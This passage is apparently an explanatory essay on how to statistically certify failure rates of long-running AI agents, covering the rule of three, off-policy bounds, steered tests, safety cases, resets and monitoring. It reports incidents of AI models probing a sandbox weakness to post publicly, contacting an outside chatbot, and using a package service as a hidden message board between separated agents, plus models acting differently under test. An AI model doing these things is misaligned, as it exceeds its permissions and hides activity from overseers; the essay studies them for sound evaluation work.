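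### The price of more long tasks

On a logarithmic scale, the width of an interval should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of informative tasks. METR's revision fits this rule fairly well. It increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, which should have narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 by a factor of about 1.5 on that scale, and the interval narrowed by about 1.7.

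By the same rule, reducing the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 12.5 to 3.5 would take four times as many long tasks, or 93 more. If each task took 20 hours and four people were timed doing it, the work would total 7,440 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $740,000, not counting task design or failed attempts. For comparison, the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000.

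The human work needed to time a fixed number of tasks grows in proportion to their length, but the length needed to test the best agents is growing exponentially. If horizons double every 3.6 months, tasks at the limit of what these agents can do become about ten times as long each year, and timing them takes about ten times as much work. Having experts estimate the times takes far less work. The estimates may be good enough if their errors are random, since random errors largely cancel, but not if experts tend to misjudge long tasks in the same direction.

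There may also be few truly long tasks to build. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly easily, and most projects that take many person-months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing it. Cotra expects this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that can't be divided.

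## What can be certified about a long-running agent

To certify an agent, an evaluator states an upper limit on how often it fails, the confidence in that limit, and the length and setting of the runs the limit covers. For example, an evaluator might state, "With 95% confidence, this version of the agent wrongly deletes data in at most 1% of 100-hour maintenance runs on our code." A limit with no stated run length means little, because an agent that stays well under it in one-hour runs may far exceed it in 100-hour runs.

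### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a series of runs without a failure. If the agent fails each run independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a series. (The estimate of 300 tasks for a 99% time horizon uses the same formula.)

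Certification is still possible after a few failures, but it takes more runs. With one failure in $n$ runs the limit is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$, so a 1% limit takes about 470 or 630 runs. The evaluator has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a developer keeps starting new series of 300 runs until one has no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing any one series, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

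To pass reliably, an agent must fail much less often than the limit allows. If it fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. For a 95% chance, it can fail no more than about once in 5,800 runs.

The runs also have to be independent samples of the intended work. An evaluator might get 300 clean runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each. Attempts at the same task usually have the same result, so in the worst case these runs amount to 30 observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks is close to 10%.

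### From one hour to a hundred

Suppose the 300 clean runs lasted one hour each. They limit the failure rate to 1% per hour. An agent exactly at that limit, with a constant failure rate, would fail during 100 hours with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To limit failures to a share $\varepsilon$ of runs that last $L$ hours, the evaluator has to show that the failure rate per hour is below about $\varepsilon/L$. By the rule of three, this takes

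$$\frac{3L}{\varepsilon}$$

clean hours. A 1% limit over 100 hours therefore takes about 30,000 clean hours, which the evaluator can collect as 30,000 one-hour runs or as 300 full runs. Doubling the length of the certified run doubles the cost. A hundred copies of the agent working around the clock would finish the test in 12.5 days.

Short runs can replace full ones only if the failure rate per hour does not rise during a run. Consider an agent that never fails in its first ten hours and then fails at a rate of 1% per hour. It would pass every one-hour test but fail in 60% of 100-hour runs. If the rate falls during a run, the limit from short runs is still valid but higher than necessary. Full runs need no assumption about the rate, because each one directly tests what the evaluator wants to certify.

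OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust short tests. In one evaluation, an internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then opened a request on a public GitHub page. A half-hour test would have missed this, and earlier models had given up before reaching that point. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so their failure rate could rise with time.

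### The limits of testing in aviation and driving

The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

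Such requirements are more reasonable than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at a rate of one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether faster testing could help. A system that receives fewer inputs during its mission needs fewer test cases. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Faster testing might therefore help with agents that spend most of their time waiting for experiments or people, provided that a simulation can skip the waiting. It does not help with agents that are busy throughout, and the tester still has to judge each result.

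Testing gets harder if the failure rate changes during a mission. Butler and Finelli note that the tester would have to place the system in random states typical of each point in the mission and test it from there. For a language-model agent, this means starting from transcripts and files left by actual earlier work. Those starting states may be unrepresentative, a risk that also affects milestone estimates.

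Confidence limits are awkward to use in decisions because they do not give the probability that the next run will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that probability with Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a constant failure rate, the chance of $t$ further clean hours after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 300 clean hours, the chance of another 100 clean hours is 75%. Raising it to 99% takes 9,900 clean hours in total, about a third of what the confidence limit requires. The two methods measure different things, but Littlewood and Strigini found that their results generally agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

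Prior evidence can help only if there are good grounds for it. In one example, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Developers often appeal to a record of good work, but that supports only modest claims. If the same development method has met the requirement in all of $n$ comparable earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful models, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of meeting the requirement.

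Driving is easier to certify than aviation, but still difficult. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula behind the rule of three to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

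The number of miles needed depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles would support the same limit on deaths. The kind of failure matters even more. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury can support a limit on them.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, criticises the calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would build such a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety beforehand, so the message instead considers how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, but strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence developers can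 justify before the first mile.

### Limits from another agent's records

Records of another agent can also support a limit, through importance weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out to compute a score that the target policy exceeds with a chosen confidence, without running it. The difficulty is the range of the weighted scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent values between 0 and a known maximum $B$. With 95% confidence, the true mean is at least

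$$\text{average} - B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For fresh runs with scores between 0 and 1, $B$ is 1, and 10,000 runs give a margin of 0.012. In the 60/40 example, the largest possible weight after 100 steps is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. With 10,000 records, the margin is about a million, on a score that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about $10^{18}$ records. The margin is this large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible weight, which belongs to a record with 100 A's in a row, and such a record is too unlikely to appear in practice.

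Thomas and colleagues avoid this by clipping the weighted scores at a cap $C$, which they choose using a small part of the records. When scores are never negative, clipping can only lower the mean, so a lower limit on the clipped mean is also a lower limit on the true score. If $\bar Y$ is the average of the clipped values and $\hat V$ their sample variance, the limit with a single cap is

$$\bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln 40}{n}} - \frac{7\,C\ln 40}{3(n-1)}.$$

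Suppose every episode in the 60/40 example scores 1. With 10,000 records of 100 steps and a cap of 100, the lower limit is typically about 0.75, which is useful. At 500 steps, even the best cap gives a limit of about 0.05, which is still valid but too low to support a decision. This is safer than relying on the ordinary standard error, which can give a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

For rare failures there is a simpler calculation. Suppose no trajectory weight can exceed $W_{\max}$. The target policy's failure probability is the average weight of failed records, counting clean ones as zero, so it is at most $W_{\max}$ times the behaviour policy's failure probability. If none of $n$ records contains a failure, the rule of three gives

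$$p_\pi(\text{failure}) \le \frac{3\,W_{\max}}{n}.$$

If the two policies differ on only 10 steps of an episode, with a 60/40 split instead of 50/50, the largest weight is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. A 1% limit for the new agent then requires about 1,900 clean records of the old one, compared with 300 fresh runs, regardless of how long the rest of the episode is. If they differ on 100 steps, the same limit requires about 25 billion records. Records can therefore be used to certify a small change to an agent whose old version has a long clean history. They are of little use after retraining, which usually changes the probabilities of most tokens a little and of some by a lot.

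### Tests steered towards failure

A tester who controls the environment can choose how often each situation arises in testing, rather than keeping the frequencies of ordinary use. Suppose two people edit the same file at once in one run out of 10,000, and the agent fails in half of those runs. The failure rate from this situation is 0.00005. Estimating it to within about 10% by ordinary testing would take roughly 2 million runs.

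Now suppose the tester creates the situation in half of all runs. About a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the weighted average is still 0.00005. The relative error is $\sqrt{3/n}$, so 300 runs are enough for 10%. The weights help here because they are small and nearly equal on the failed runs. In the ideal design, every run would fail, and the different kinds of failure would occur in the same proportions as in normal use. Every failure would then have a weight equal to the failure rate. The tester cannot build this design without already knowing the failure rate, but an approximation can still save a lot of work.

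If the tester changes the environment's behaviour at every step of a long run, the weights multiply, which can bring back the curse of horizon. To deal with this, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres, removed the uneventful moments from the training data, and let the surrounding cars depart from normal driving only when the situation was critical. At all other steps the ratio is 1, so those steps leave the weight unchanged. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speedup of that size would cut 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000, if the model of normal traffic is right.

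In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviours by extrapolating from the most dangerous test queries. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model shows a particular behaviour, such as helping to make a dangerous chemical, even if it never does so in an ordinary test. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries increases, and they used this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts are not guaranteed limits, because they assume that the pattern continues and that future queries come from the same source. They also concern queries rather than runs of many hours, in which the dangerous situation may arise from the agent's own earlier work.

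Steered tests can miss failures that the tester did not anticipate. Suppose a second situation arises once in 10,000 normal runs, and the agent always fails in it. The tester does not know about it and devotes half of the runs to the first situation, so the second arises only once in 20,000 runs. There is a 98.5% chance that it never appears in 300 runs. The tester would then report a failure rate of about 0.00005 with a small margin of error, although the true rate is 0.00015. The estimator is unbiased only because about one tester in 67 would see the second situation and report a rate that is far too high.

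### What invalidates a limit

Every limit so far assumes that the certified agent will meet the same kind of work as in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the reliability of software belongs to the software in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The damage from new tasks can still be bounded. If a share $s$ of future work is of a kind that the tests did not cover, and the agent might always fail at it, the limit rises from $\varepsilon$ to

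$$(1-s)\,\varepsilon + s.$$

With a 1% limit and 5% new work, this is about 6%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the mix of tasks is changing, which more clean runs on the old tasks will not show.

An update to the model has a similar effect. Developers repair an agent after it fails, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the system. High confidence in the repaired version therefore requires another long period of operation. Their data also show diminishing returns from repairs. During the testing of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 hours after 40 failures and 1,054 hours after 130, if the recorded times are in hours. Over the same period, the total testing time grew from 22 times the estimated mean to 70 times. The largest faults tend to appear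 first, so later repairs remove smaller ones.

Comparing the next-step choices of the old and new versions is rarely enough to preserve the old limit. Even if their choices differ by at most 0.0001 at each step, the $T\varepsilon$ bound allows the failure probability of a 1,000-step run to rise by up to 10 percentage points.

An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. If a model recognises tests and takes more care in them, tests without failures are evidence only about its careful behaviour. Running ten times as many would divide the calculated limit by ten without adding any evidence about real work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because test files may be tidier than real ones, or a simulated colleague may answer at once where a real one would take two days.

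Testers can reduce the gap by building tests from real work. OpenAI replays records from its coding agent Codex to measure how a new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. But when OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misconduct to test new safeguards, it noted that the model would not necessarily repeat the misconduct, partly because the environments were imperfect reconstructions. If the model doesn't misbehave in a replay, the safeguards may have worked, or the replay may not have recreated the conditions that led to the misconduct.

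### What safety cases and rules require

In established safety-critical industries, developers often have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new levels of capability bring complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

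Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company controls models during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence doesn't meet the criteria, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The conditions the newspaper describes are reviews, tests and monitoring, and they don't include a failure limit for a stated length of run.

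The numbers in that description measure how quickly OpenAI responds. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In an incident on 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. Fast responses can reduce the harm from a failure, but they do not limit how often failures occur. A certificate for 100-hour runs would need figures for both response time and failure frequency.

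OpenAI's older release standard leaves more to judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The phrase "sufficiently minimized" contains no probability, so two careful reviewers could interpret the same clean test differently. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

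Laws have so far focused on severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which concerns catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act, which concerns systemic risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk is systemic under the framework if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. This definition sets a minimum severity but doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be over a given number of hours.

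Company policies often include a timetable for testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments on when and how often to evaluate a model, for example during training, before deployment and after deployment. Regular evaluation limits how long a certificate can stay out of date after an update, but it does not determine how long each test run should be.

OpenAI was more specific on that point in July 2026, when it wrote that tests should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of runs in real use. It also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored limited access to the model. The report does not give the number of runs or hours, so outsiders cannot use this result to calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure. A hundred sessions running continuously for three weeks would total about 50,000 hours,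 enough to support a limit of 1% for a 100-hour run. Five sessions would total about 2,500 hours, and the limit for a run of that length would be 11%.

Older industries combine numerical targets with other evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. AI developers could adopt a modest version of this practice now by publishing the number, length and source of their clean runs. This would take almost no effort and would show which claims rest on tests and which on judgement.

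### Short runs with resets

If an agent has passed only one-hour tests, an operator can also make those tests apply to longer work by stopping the agent every hour and starting a fresh copy. No copy runs for more than an hour, so it doesn't matter whether the failure rate would rise after that. After 30,000 clean one-hour runs, a 1% limit on the chance of failure holds for 100 hours of work divided this way.

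Resets protect against risk that grows during a session, but not against a constant risk in every session. They also do not reduce the number of hours required. After only 300 clean runs, the operator still has to allow for a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 one-hour sessions.

A restart also has to clear everything that could carry a problem forward. A fresh copy of the agent usually inherits files, notes and half-finished changes, which may contain the previous copy's mistakes. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model wrote files into an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. Restarting those agents would not have removed the messages. If the work needs a handover, the tests have to start from real handovers, including some from late in a project.

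Short sessions are the better choice for work that divides naturally, such as answering separate requests or fixing unrelated bugs. They may lose too much on a month-long research project, because each new copy spends time reconstructing what the last one knew and may misunderstand it. In that case, the operator needs evidence from long runs.

### Extending the limit in stages

Long runs cost less if the agent does useful work during them. An operator could start with one-hour runs under close monitoring, move to two hours after 300 clean runs, and keep doubling the length in the same way. Completing 300 clean runs at every length up to 128 hours takes 76,500 hours, about twice the 38,400 hours of the final stage alone. To have 95% confidence that all eight limits are right, the operator needs about 505 clean runs at each stage instead of 300. After a substantial update, it is safest to start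 again from one-hour runs.

OpenAI followed a looser version of this plan. It deployed a long-running model for limited internal use, paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, added tests based on those failures, and restored access under monitoring. The episode supports staged use as a way to discover unknown failures, and it shows why the operator should not treat passing the first tests as permission for unlimited runs.

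Monitoring can support a lower limit on an agent's rate of harm than on its rate of failure. Suppose 300 hours without a failure limit the failure rate to 1% per hour, and testers then stage 30 known failures, all of which the monitor catches in time to prevent harm. By the rule of three, the monitor misses at most about 10% of failures. Testers can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold, and together they put the rate of harmful failures at no more than about 0.1% per hour, or just under 10% over 100 hours at a constant rate. This holds only if real failures are as easy to catch as the staged ones.

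In monitored use, whether a run's hours count as clean depends on why the person stopped it. A run that ends after five hours because the task is finished contributes five clean hours. Counting those hours as clean when the person stopped the run because something looked wrong would make the agent appear safer than it is. A certificate for monitored runs does not automatically apply to unmonitored ones.

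Staged extension works for failures that the operator can detect and repair, such as broken code in a system with backups. It cannot establish that a disaster is very unlikely. Showing that the risk is below one in a million per 100-hour run would take 300 million hours without a disaster, or about 340 years with 100 copies working around the clock. For disasters, the operator has to rely on limits to what the agent can reach, and test those limits separately.
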